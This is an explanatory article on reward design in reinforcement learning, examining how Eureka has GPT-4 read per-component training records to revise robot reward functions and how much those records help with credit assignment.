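# Assigning credit to the parts of a reward through text feedback in reinforcement learning

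## Rewards made of parts, and how they are revised

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores each action the program takes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that lead to high scores become more common. Engineers use the method to teach simulated robots to walk, grasp and balance, and AI developers use it to train language models. In robotics, the reward function is usually a sum of several terms, such as one for reaching an object, one for lifting it and one that discourages wasted effort. When the trained robot fails at its task, whoever wrote the reward function has to work out which term is at fault.

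*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model read a written log of how each reward term behaved during training and then rewrite the reward. Many later systems do the same, and researchers disagree about how much the log helps.

### Policies, episodes and checkpoints

At each time step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, s (such as joint angles and the position of a cup), and picks an action, a (such as how hard to drive each motor). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In this literature it is nearly always a neural network, and learning means changing the numbers inside it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to an end point or a time limit.

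The reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to each state and action. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, a system that builds rewards from reusable parts, define as

J(π; R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is an average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later. Only R describes the task, so if R is wrong, better learning only produces a policy that is better at the wrong task.

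A training run is the full process of training a policy under one reward function, often for a million time steps or more. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during the run. By measuring performance at several checkpoints, a designer can tell whether the policy never learned or learned and then got worse.

### Components, weights and scale

Liu and colleagues write a reward made of K parts as

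R(s,a) = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ(s,a), for k = 1 to K

Each mₖ is a reward component, a small formula for one aspect of the behaviour, and each wₖ is the weight that multiplies it. Ma and colleagues give an example for a simulated robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. Its three components appear below, with their values at an invented moment when the orientation is off by 0.1 (by the code's own measure), the nearest fingertip is 0.05 from the object, and the object is barely turning.

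| Component | Formula | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | e^(−30 × mismatch) | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Distance | e^(−10 × fingertip gap) | 0.607 | 0.3 | 0.182 |
| Angular velocity penalty | e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above a speed of 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Rotation is the point of the task and has the largest weight, but distance contributes about seven times as much at this moment because its formula falls off more gently and so gives larger values. People in the field call the size of a component's values its scale. You can learn little from a weight without knowing the scale of the component it multiplies. Liu and colleagues give differences in importance and output size as their reason for not weighting all components equally.

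As written, the angular velocity term penalizes slow turning more than fast spinning, although its name and minus sign suggest a penalty on spinning the object too fast. The exponential shrinks as speed grows, so the penalty is about 0.2 per step for an object turning just above the threshold and about 0.001 for one turning at a speed of 1.5.

### The reward design problem

What the policy learns from and what the designer wants are different things. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the separation precise, and Ma and colleagues adapted a later version of their definition to rewards written as code. A reward design problem has four ingredients: a world model M (the states, the actions, and how actions change states), a space 𝓡 of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns a reward into a trained policy, and a task score F that grades the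 policy. The aim is to find

R* = argmax F(A_M(R)), over all R in 𝓡

F is often very simple. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark paper that runs many reward-writing methods under the same conditions, includes a task where a robot arm must lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. F for this task is the share of test episodes in which the arm succeeds, so eight successes in ten episodes give F = 0.8.

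The designer can query F but has no formula for how it depends on R. To learn how changing a weight affects the score, the designer has to train a policy under the new reward and test it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as two nested searches, an outer one for a good reward and an inner one in which the agent learns to behave under that reward. Each step of the outer search requires a complete inner search.

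F can sometimes be used directly as the reward, and Ma and colleagues include policies trained this way as a baseline. But a success signal provides no guidance until the first success, and a robot making random movements may never succeed. More generally, if 𝓡 contains F, the best reward in 𝓡 cannot do worse than F and may do much better.

Singh, Lewis and Barto showed this with an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. Penalising thirst therefore raised F, even though thirst appears nowhere in F. It did so only within a narrow range of penalties, with a peak at 0.04 when rewards could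 run from −1 to 1. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too seldom to score well. This is discouraging for anyone revising a sum of parts, because a useful component with a poor weight can look useless.

### Shaping, and when a bonus is safe

Rewarding partial progress is called shaping. It helps a learner reach a distant goal, but it can also change what the goal is. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016; lecture slides on the paper of the same title) gives an example with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, the best plan is never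 to reach the goal. Something similar happened to Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes. Their simulated bicycle drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because they had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but had not punished it for driving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid the problem. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which one can picture as height on a hillside. Then let the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ be the discounted change in height:

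bonus(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, a forward step still scores −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward step now scores −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip of one step each way totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

The general argument is short. Over a whole episode the potentials of the states in between cancel, so the bonuses add up to a quantity that does not depend on the route. Put in terms of single decisions, let Q*(s,a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. With the bonus in place this becomes Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). The same amount comes off every action available in that state, the ranking of the actions stays as it was, and so does the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the world. (Multiplying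 the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

The components in the robot hand's reward do not have this form. The distance term gives reward on every step for being near the object, even if the hand makes no progress. A hand that rests a fingertip on the object and never turns it collects close to 0.3 per step until the episode ends. This need not ruin training, since turning the object earns more, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

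Not every component should be a potential difference. A penalty on violent movement, for example, is meant to change which policy is best. The guarantee that potential differences leave the best policy unchanged also covers only the end point of learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q for each state and action. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting those estimates at the potential Φ. A bad starting guess can slow learning, and in a training run with a fixed budget, slow learning may end in a policy that fails, as a wrong reward may.

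### The revision loop

Even with theory, designers therefore still need a good deal of trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* breaks the process into stages that nearly all the automated methods share. When a language model designs the reward, the work divides as follows.

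1. Propose. The language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulated environment, often its source code, and writes one or more candidate rewards as Python functions. The experimenters withhold the reference reward, the one that ships with the benchmark.
2. Check. An ordinary program runs the code to catch errors. Some methods test more than that. CARD, for example, keeps recordings of earlier episodes and rejects a new reward before training if it fails to rank successful episodes above failed ones.
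3. Train. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy under each surviving candidate. The language model usually has no part in this.
4. Evaluate. Benchmark code runs the trained policies and computes the task score. Where a method has no access to the score, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, can rate frames from the episodes instead.
5. Select. A fixed rule picks the reward to build on, most simply the one with the highest score. Some methods keep a whole population of rewards alive, or a search tree.
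6. Revise. The language model receives the selected reward together with feedback about how training went, and writes new candidates. The loop then returns to the check.

The candidate rewards in a single round of Eureka can produce very different policies. In one round recorded in the benchmark paper, the language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed the check, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a record of how the values of its components, including "reach", "press" and "center", had changed during training. The paper's full searches last five such rounds, so for most methods the designer gets 40 training runs.

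Revisions can take several forms. In the robot hand example, the language model sharpened the rotation term by raising a constant from 20 to 30, and later added the angular velocity term and the weights. An earlier version had mistakenly rewarded the hand for staying away from the object by adding the raw distance between fingertip and object as a positive term, and the model replaced that term with the decaying exponential. Edits this substantial may be the exception. The benchmark paper finds diminishing returns from later rounds and suggests this is probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the model mainly adjusts coefficients after the first round.

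### Two meanings of credit assignment

Component credit assignment means deciding which component of a reward deserves the credit or blame for a result. Most papers with "credit assignment" in the title are instead about temporal credit assignment, which means deciding which action in an episode led to the reward that followed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 recent papers on temporal credit assignment for language models, where the only reward often arrives at the end of the episode. For example, an agent may take dozens of turns and make one bad tool call at turn 3, and that call then receives the same penalty as all the sound steps after it.

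The additive formula makes the relation between the two problems easy to see. Because R is a sum, the expected return splits by component:

J(π; R) = Σₖ wₖ · E[ Σₜ γᵗ mₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The reward values from one episode can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each time step and a row for each component. In temporal credit assignment, the learning algorithm compares columns during a training run, while the reward stays fixed. In component credit assignment, the reward designer compares rows between runs in order to change the reward. The designer wants to know how much each component helped or hurt the task score F, but the grid does not include F. Adding up a row gives only the amount of reward that the component supplied.

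### Two recipients of text feedback

"Text feedback" is similarly ambiguous, because the text can go to the reward designer or to the policy. A message to the designer might read "The cube reaches the target height but is immediately dropped", followed by advice to increase the reward for holding. The policy never receives that message, and in most of this work it could not use it, because it is a network that maps positions and velocities to motor commands. The message affects behaviour only if the designer changes R and another training run follows. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists the feedback used by twelve such methods. Eight of them return statistics on individual components, and in all twelve the feedback goes to the designer.

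When the policy is itself a language model, it can take the critique directly as input, which is the idea behind reinforcement learning from text feedback. The critique is then about the policy's own answer or action, and it can have an effect without anyone rewriting a reward function.

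## Why one success score says little about the parts

At a minimum, a reward designer receives the task score after a training run, for example "success rate: 0%". Ma and colleagues considered sending the language model only this number, but argued that it gives no useful information about why a reward works or fails. Their claim rests on several separate problems, some of which can be fixed without using reward components.

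### Two rewards that both score zero

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer, and its gripper starts 0.2 m from the handle. The task score F is the share of test episodes in which the drawer is open at the end. In a very similar test task from Eureka, an arm has to open a cabinet, and F is 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise, so an opening of 0.38 scores the same as never touching the cabinet.

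Reward A is the sum of a drawer term, which grows as the drawer opens, and a grasp term exp(−50d), where d is the distance from gripper to handle in metres. At the starting position the grasp term is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and moving one centimetre closer adds about 0.00003. Random variation between episodes will hide a difference that small, so in practice the grasp term gives the robot no guidance. The term reaches 0.37 only when the gripper is 2 cm from the handle, and an arm moving at random may never get there. With a coefficient of 5 instead of 50, the term would already be about 0.37 at the start, and moving one centimetre closer would add about 0.019, roughly 640 times as much.

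Reward B has this gentler grasp term and a drawer term, each worth at most 1 per step, and an effort penalty of 10 for every step on which the arm moves. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, opening the drawer takes at least 50 steps of movement, and there is no discounting. Opening the drawer then incurs a total penalty of at least 500 and earns at most 400 from the other two terms. An arm that stays still earns about 74, so the policy learns to stay still.

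Both rewards score 0%, but the designer has to lower the coefficient in A and the effort penalty in B. Neither change would help the other reward, because A has no effort penalty and B already has the lower coefficient. More training might help with A, since the best policy under A still opens the drawer and a longer or luckier run could find it. It would not help with B, where the best policy is to do nothing and a better learning algorithm would only reach that policy sooner.

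### More possible faults than possible scores

Many different rewards can lead to the same score, as in the drawer example. The designer chooses several formulas and weights, but training and testing reduce them to one number. If a reward has three components and each can be too weak, about right or too strong, there are 27 possible diagnoses. A test of ten episodes has only 11 possible results, from zero to ten successes, so some diagnoses must share a result. A longer test would give finer scores, but a score of 43% still wouldn't show which component was responsible.

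Some of this overlap is harmless. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus have the same best policy, so a designer needs to tell them apart only if one is slower to learn from. The overlap matters when two rewards fail for different reasons, as A and B do.

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent Reward* that when the only reward comes at the end of an episode, methods that spread it back over the steps produce ambiguous attributions if they ignore that performance has several aspects. In their system, LaRe, a language model writes code that rates the agent's behaviour on several aspects, and the system computes a reward for each step from those ratings. They report that on some tasks this trained better policies than the true reward did. Their work supports the premise that one number hides several aspects of performance, but it addresses credit assignment over time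 and among agents, and does not address how a designer should find a faulty component.

Different rewards are most likely to share a score on hard tasks, where nearly every early candidate scores exactly zero. A reward that brings the gripper to the handle then scores the same as one that leaves the arm waving in the air, so the designer has no basis for building on the first. This happens because the score is pass-or-fail. Ma and colleagues instead score their quadcopter task by the negative of the distance to the target, so a near miss scores higher than a wide one. In one of their two-handed tasks, the hands push two blocks to separate goals, and the score is 0.5 when only the left block arrives. A designer who sees 0.5 on that task knows that the right block is the problem, but not which component of the reward to change.

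A score taken at the end of training also doesn't show how training went. A policy that never learned to open the drawer and one that learned and then lost the skill can both finish at 0%. Ma and colleagues instead report the highest of ten checkpoint scores for each run, but then a policy that succeeds halfway through and later collapses can get the same score as one that keeps its skill. Logging F at every checkpoint solves both problems and doesn't require a record of the reward components.

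### The learning algorithm's share of the score

The score also depends on the algorithm that trained the policy and on its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the policy. Ma and colleagues give this as their second reason for reporting more than the score. In their own experiments, they trained every policy with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, and they suspect this is why training under Eureka's rewards was less smooth.

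The most direct evidence comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and universities who had each designed a reward in the previous year. Of these, 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error (the 92% that Ma and colleagues cite). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars and also found the practice pervasive.

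The other figure that Ma and colleagues take from this survey, that 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal, does not match the published answers. The closest question asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and four of the 24 said no, which leaves at most 83%. In answer to the same question, 13 respondents said they had seen performance level off too low and had changed the reward, while 11 said they had changed the algorithm or its settings. Respondents could tick both, but a low plateau evidently does not show whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault.

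Booth and colleagues then tested how much the quality of a reward depends on the algorithm. They used a version of the grid world from Singh, Lewis and Barto, in which the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers removed obviously wrong candidates and trained ten agents with Q-learning on each of the remaining 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by the number of steps the agents spent not hungry over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that human participants had written.

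They compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column below converts τ into the approximate share of reward pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties, where chance would give 50%. PPO, A2C and DDQN are standard algorithms for training neural networks, and Eureka uses PPO.

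| What changed | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
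| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

These values are very low, though they probably overstate the problem somewhat. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, so some change in the rankings is expected. Training is also random, and with only ten runs per reward, two rankings made under identical settings would not agree completely. The measure also covers the whole of training, so a reward that is slow to learn from ranks low even if the final policy is good.

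The extreme cases are harder to dismiss because Booth and colleagues retrained some of them 1,000 times each. One reward averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000 non-hungry steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. A designer who saw only the first result would have discarded a reward that needed a different discount factor.

A reward is overfitted to one algorithm when it beats another reward under that algorithm but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms. People overfit their rewards in this way without noticing. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train the best agent they could in the grid world, and let them choose the reward, algorithm and settings. The researchers then retrained each person's rewards under three algorithms with fixed settings. Of the 22 participants who had tried several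 rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one algorithm. One participant had dropped a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031. A smaller share, 11 of 24 participants, had passed over a reward that was clearly better on average across all three algorithms.

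These participants had more information than a final score. Their software plotted the score and return for every episode and mapped where the agent spent its time. But each plot came from a run with one algorithm and one group of settings, as a component record does. The study used one small grid world, and its rewards were tables of four numbers instead of weighted sums, so it provides stronger evidence about the dependence on algorithms than about finding a bad component.

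### Luck

Two training runs with the same reward and algorithm can end differently, because the policy network starts from random numbers and explores at random. Eureka uses a single training run for each intermediate reward and five for the final one.

Eureka picks the best of 16 candidates in each round, which favours lucky candidates when results are noisy. Suppose 16 equally mediocre rewards each produce a working policy in one training run out of five. If each is trained once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The language model would then receive that reward as the round's success and try to build on whatever seemed to make it work, even though the reward was no better than the other 15.

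In Booth and colleagues' grid world experiments, one of the widest gaps between DDQN and A2C was for a reward that averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs. When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs for each algorithm, the reported intervals centred on about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap was real, but the first estimate was nearly twice as large because the researchers had picked this reward for its extreme result.

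A designer can tell whether a score reflects the reward or luck by training with the same reward several times. Testing components by removing them one at a time multiplies the number of runs again. A component record needs no extra runs because it comes from one the designer has already done, but if that run was lucky, the record reflects that luck too.

### What the score is still needed for

Despite these faults, the designer needs the task score F to choose between candidates. Total reward can't replace it because each candidate defines reward in its own way, and multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the total without changing which policy is best. Component values can't be compared across candidates either. One candidate's "distance" term may run from 0 to 1 and another's from −50 to 0, and a third candidate may have no such term. F is the only measure that applies equally to all of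 them, and Ma and colleagues accept it as the "holistic ground-truth metric" though they complain that it explains nothing.

The score also exposes rewards that the policy can earn without doing the intended task. One participant in the grid world study reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved 1, that being both was worst and deserved −1, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. Its best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns up to 60 over a 200-step episode. The total reward curve would look like successful training, while F, which counts the steps without hunger, would stay near zero. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over an episode.

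## The view that a language model can assign credit by reading component records

Eureka uses the task score to choose which reward to build on. To decide how to change that reward, it also has a language model read a component record (the values of each reward component, logged during training).

Ma and colleagues justify adding the component values to the feedback by saying that the score alone "lacks in credit assignment". A reward written as code separates its components, so a log of their values shows which ones the learning algorithm raised. A language model that has both the log and the code can then edit only the component that needs work.

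This claim is narrower than the phrase "credit assignment" suggests. A component record shows how well the algorithm optimized each component under one group of settings. It doesn't show whether a component that stayed low caused the robot to fail, so in Eureka the language model has to judge that.

### From a training run to text

A Eureka search starts by prompting GPT-4 with the task description, general advice on writing rewards, and the part of the environment's source code that defines what the policy can observe. A script removes the rest of the code, which keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's internals. The prompt has no task-specific template and no sample reward.

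The reward function that GPT-4 writes must return the total reward and a Python dictionary, which is a set of labelled values, with one entry for each component. For the robot hand described earlier, the labels are "rotation_reward", "distance_reward" and "angular_velocity_penalty". Without the dictionary, the training program would receive only the sum and could not log the parts. If GPT-4 applies a function such as an exponential to a component, it must also give that component its own named constant, called a temperature, to set how steep the function is. A later edit can then change the steepness for one component without changing the others.

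During training, the program measures every dictionary entry at regular intervals and averages it over the copies of the robot that it simulates in parallel. In the examples that Ma and colleagues print, the interval is 100 or 300 epochs, where an epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy. The record lists ten values for each component, followed by a maximum, mean and minimum, and does the same for the success rate and the episode length. The maximum and minimum cover more measurements than the ten listed. In one record, the listed success figures climb to 8.83, but the maximum is 9.29.

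An ordinary program pastes these numbers into a fixed template, and the result is what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. Despite the name, no language model has interpreted anything at this stage. (They also tried a version in which a person writes the feedback instead.)

In the robot hand example, the dictionary stores each component's value before weighting, so the record shows the size of mₖ and not of wₖ · mₖ. A component with a large recorded value may therefore contribute little to the total reward. Labels can also be misleading, as in the record for a running humanoid, where the task score is named "consecutive_successes" although it measures forward speed for that task.

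### The reading rules

Below the numbers, the template gives GPT-4 three rules for reading them:

1. The zero-success rule: if the success rate is always near zero, the model must rewrite the entire reward function.
2. The flat-component rule: if a component's values are nearly identical throughout, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written. The model may consider changing its scale or temperature, rewriting it, or discarding it.
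3. The magnitude rule: if some components are much larger than others, the model must rescale them to a proper range.

The model has to analyse each component this way before it writes any code, so credit assignment in Eureka takes place in a few sentences at the start of the model's reply.

### A worked record

In reward A of the drawer example, the grasp term exp(−50d), with d in metres, was too steep to guide the arm from its starting position 20 cm from the handle. Suppose the designer adds a small effort penalty and a reach term that rises from 0 at 20 cm to 1 at 12 cm, and no further. An invented record of the training run, shortened to five measurements, might look like this:

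| Point in training | Reach | Grasp | Drawer | Effort penalty | Success rate | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 200 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.00 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 200 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 200 |
| End | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 200 |
| Max | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 200 |
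| Mean | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.00 | 200 |
| Min | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 200 |

The arm has learned to bring its gripper to about 12 cm from the handle and to move more gently, but it goes no closer. At 12 cm the grasp term is exp(−6), or 0.0025, and the next centimetre adds only 0.0016. The right edit is to change only the constant in that term. Lowering it from 50 to 5, for example, makes the next centimetre add 0.028, which gives the arm a stronger incentive to move closer.

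The flat-component rule leads to this edit if the model picks the right component and the right remedy. The grasp and drawer terms are equally flat, but the drawer term is flat only because the gripper never reaches the handle. The rule also allows the model to discard a flat component, and discarding the grasp term would leave nothing to guide the arm over the last 12 cm.

The zero-success rule, however, requires the model to discard the whole function, including the reach term that worked. The magnitude rule would probably lead it to shrink the reach term, since reach is about nine times the size of the effort penalty and everything else is zero. The template has no order of priority for such cases. It also uses "must" for the wrong edits, the rewrite and the rescaling, but only "may consider" for the repair.

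A competent reader can still find the fault by combining the record with the code. The reach values show roughly where the gripper is, and the grasp formula gives the grasp reward at that position. Anyone who knows how drawers work knows that grasping comes before pulling. GPT-4 has the record and the code and presumably knows this too, which is the best argument for using a language model instead of a fixed program.

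With the record, a designer can also distinguish faults that look the same in the score. In the record for reward B, which taught the arm to stay still, the effort penalty would start near −10 and shrink to 0, while grasp settled at 0.37, so a designer would suspect the penalty at once. The early measurements are essential because the arm has stopped moving by the end of training, and the penalty that caused the failure looks harmless at 0.00.

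Rounding can also hide useful information. Eureka's printed records round values to two decimal places. In the invented run, the grasp term grows about 55-fold as the gripper moves from 20 cm to 12 cm, but it is recorded as 0.00 throughout.

A reward can work well even with a steep grasp term. Ma and colleagues publish a reward for their cabinet task whose grasp term equals exp(−40d) when both fingers are a distance d from the handle, which is about 0.0003 at 20 cm. That reward easily beat the human-written one. Its approach term, 1/(1 + 20d), kept rising all the way to the handle, so the arm did not depend on the grasp term for guidance.

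### Edits from real runs

In the clearest published case, GPT-4 revised the reward for a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. It first dropped a component because all its values were 0. The next reward had a velocity term, the exponential of forward speed, and a posture term, the exponential of torso height. During training, the velocity term rose from 1.05 to 204, while the posture term stayed between 3.25 and 3.31 at all ten listed measurements. GPT-4 wrote that the posture term seemed to have little effect on learning because its values hardly changed. It raised the temperatures of both terms and added a penalty on energy use. The task score then rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

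The edit followed the magnitude rule. In this code the temperature divides the speed or height, so raising it flattens the curve. The same motion that earned 204 for velocity and 3.3 for posture would now earn at most 2.9 and 1.1. It is less clear whether posture had been useless, because episodes had lengthened from 26 steps to 136. This suggests that the robot was staying on its feet longer, which an average per step does not reflect.

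In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to one target orientation after another. The reward's only component, for rotation, rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second measurement and then stayed near 0.3, while the score, the number of consecutive successes, climbed from 0 to almost 9. GPT-4 did not strictly apply the flat-component rule. It rated the rotation term mostly adequate, which was sensible given the rising score, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The score then rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

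The new penalty did not work as described in GPT-4's explanation. It equals exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above a speed of 5, so the penalty per step is about 1 just over the threshold and about 0.00005 at a speed of 6. A hand that spins the object very fast is barely penalized. The later version of this reward, described earlier, has the same mistake. The score may have risen because the hand learned to avoid a narrow band of speeds, or because of luck, since each of these rewards had only one training run during the search.

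Ma and colleagues also started some searches from a human-written reward rather than one written by GPT-4. They report that on every task they tried, the resulting reward beat both the human reward and the one Eureka produced from scratch. They suggest that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. If so, many human-written rewards need the kind of rescaling that a component record is supposed to guide.

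One such task has two hands throw and catch an object. The human reward, slightly rearranged, was

exp(−10 × distance − 0.2 × rotation error)

where distance is how far the object is from its goal. The record showed distance falling from 0.41 to 0.21 and the rotation error stuck near 2.2. GPT-4 cited the flat-component rule almost word for word. It said it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and keep the distance component as it was. The new reward works out as

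exp(−12.5 × distance − 0.1 × rotation error)

GPT-4 had halved the coefficient on rotation and raised the one on distance, the reverse of its stated plan. Success still rose from 33% to 64%, probably because the task score counts only the object's position, so a reward that gives rotation less weight suits it better. The record was accurate, but GPT-4's explanation does not show how the record led to the better reward.

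The dictionary made this mistake harder to notice because it stored the raw rotation error under the label "rot_reward", both before and after the edit. Another record would therefore have shown the angle again, not how the new temperature affected the reward.

A kettle task tests the conflict between the rules. One hand has to hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and they must bring the spout to the bucket. The human reward penalised the distance of each hand's fingertips from its handle. It also included a term for bringing the kettle and bucket together, worth 0.5 − 2x, where x is the distance from spout to bucket. This term was 0 unless both hands were close to their handles. In the training run that produced the record, the success rate never exceeded 1%.

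GPT-4 should have started again under the zero-success rule, but it kept all three components. It applied an exponential to the fingertip distances and changed the third term to 1 − 2x with a weight of 5. Success rose from the 11% reported for the human reward to 91%.

GPT-4 explained the change in terms of scale and balance, but the edit may have worked for a more specific reason. In the old reward, 0.5 − 2x was negative whenever the spout was more than 0.25 from the bucket, so bringing both hands close to their handles could replace a 0 with a penalty. In the new reward, the term stays positive up to 0.5, which removes much of this problem. The problem is visible in the code but hard to see in the record, where the term's average stays near zero.

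In these examples the record helped GPT-4 decide where to look, and the rewards improved. GPT-4's explanation is wrong for the throwing task and doubtful for the robot hand. Eureka can still work when the explanation is wrong, because it trains a policy under the new reward and checks the score without ever testing the explanation.

### How much of the search the model reads

In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards from the same prompt, and only the highest-scoring one goes into the next prompt with its record. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues run five independent searches per task, for a total of 80 training runs per search and 400 per task. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

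GPT-4 reads only four of the 80 resulting records. It reads none from the last round, because no round follows it. The four it reads belong to the candidates that least need diagnosis.

In the button-press run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, the model received only the record of the best of the eight rewards, which reached 89%. It did not receive the record of the reward that scored 0%, where a component had presumably gone badly wrong. Choosing the best reward had already avoided that fault without anyone identifying it.

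The model reads records of complete failures only when every candidate in a round fails. On a task with a pass-or-fail score, those candidates all tie at zero, so the selection rule has no basis for choosing which candidate's record the model reads.

Drawing 16 samples also reduces the harm from a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 writes 16 separate replies to the same record, and may identify a different component as the problem in each. If one reply contains a good edit, for whatever reason, the next round builds on it. A published follow-up reward is therefore likely to be the best of 16 attempts, and does not show how well the model typically reads a record.

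Eureka also gives GPT-4 almost no memory of earlier rounds. To save space, the prompt keeps only the original instructions and the latest reward with its record. Ma and colleagues say this worked well in practice. To find out what a component does, though, a designer would naturally change it and compare the two runs. Eureka's search makes many such changes, but GPT-4 sees only one run's record at a time, so it cannot compare component values before and after an edit. If doubling a weight did harm in round two, GPT-4 may double it again in round four.

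### Results with and without the component record

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 involving a pair of robot hands. They report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. This figure apparently includes ties, since Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), including all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones. Eureka also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen through many cycles, after training it to turn the pen to random orientations.

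They also report an average improvement of 52% over the human rewards, on a normalised scale:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the result of training a policy directly on the task score. A method that does no better than this gets 0. If the human reward beat the sparse baseline, a method that matches the human reward gets 1. Some tasks produced extreme values, such as 11.98 for the cabinet reward with the steep grasp term. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few tasks could not dominate the result.

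These results are for the whole system, which includes hundreds of training runs per task and selection by the true task score. To measure the contribution of the component record, Ma and colleagues removed it from the feedback, leaving only the task score at successive checkpoints. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger on tasks where the policy observes more values, which range in number from 4 for balancing a pole on a cart to 211 for one of the robot hands. Ma and colleagues argue that targeted edits matter more on the harder tasks because more quantities have to work together.

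This is good evidence that the longer feedback helped GPT-4. The weaker version still received the score at every checkpoint, so the extra benefit must have come from something else in the feedback.

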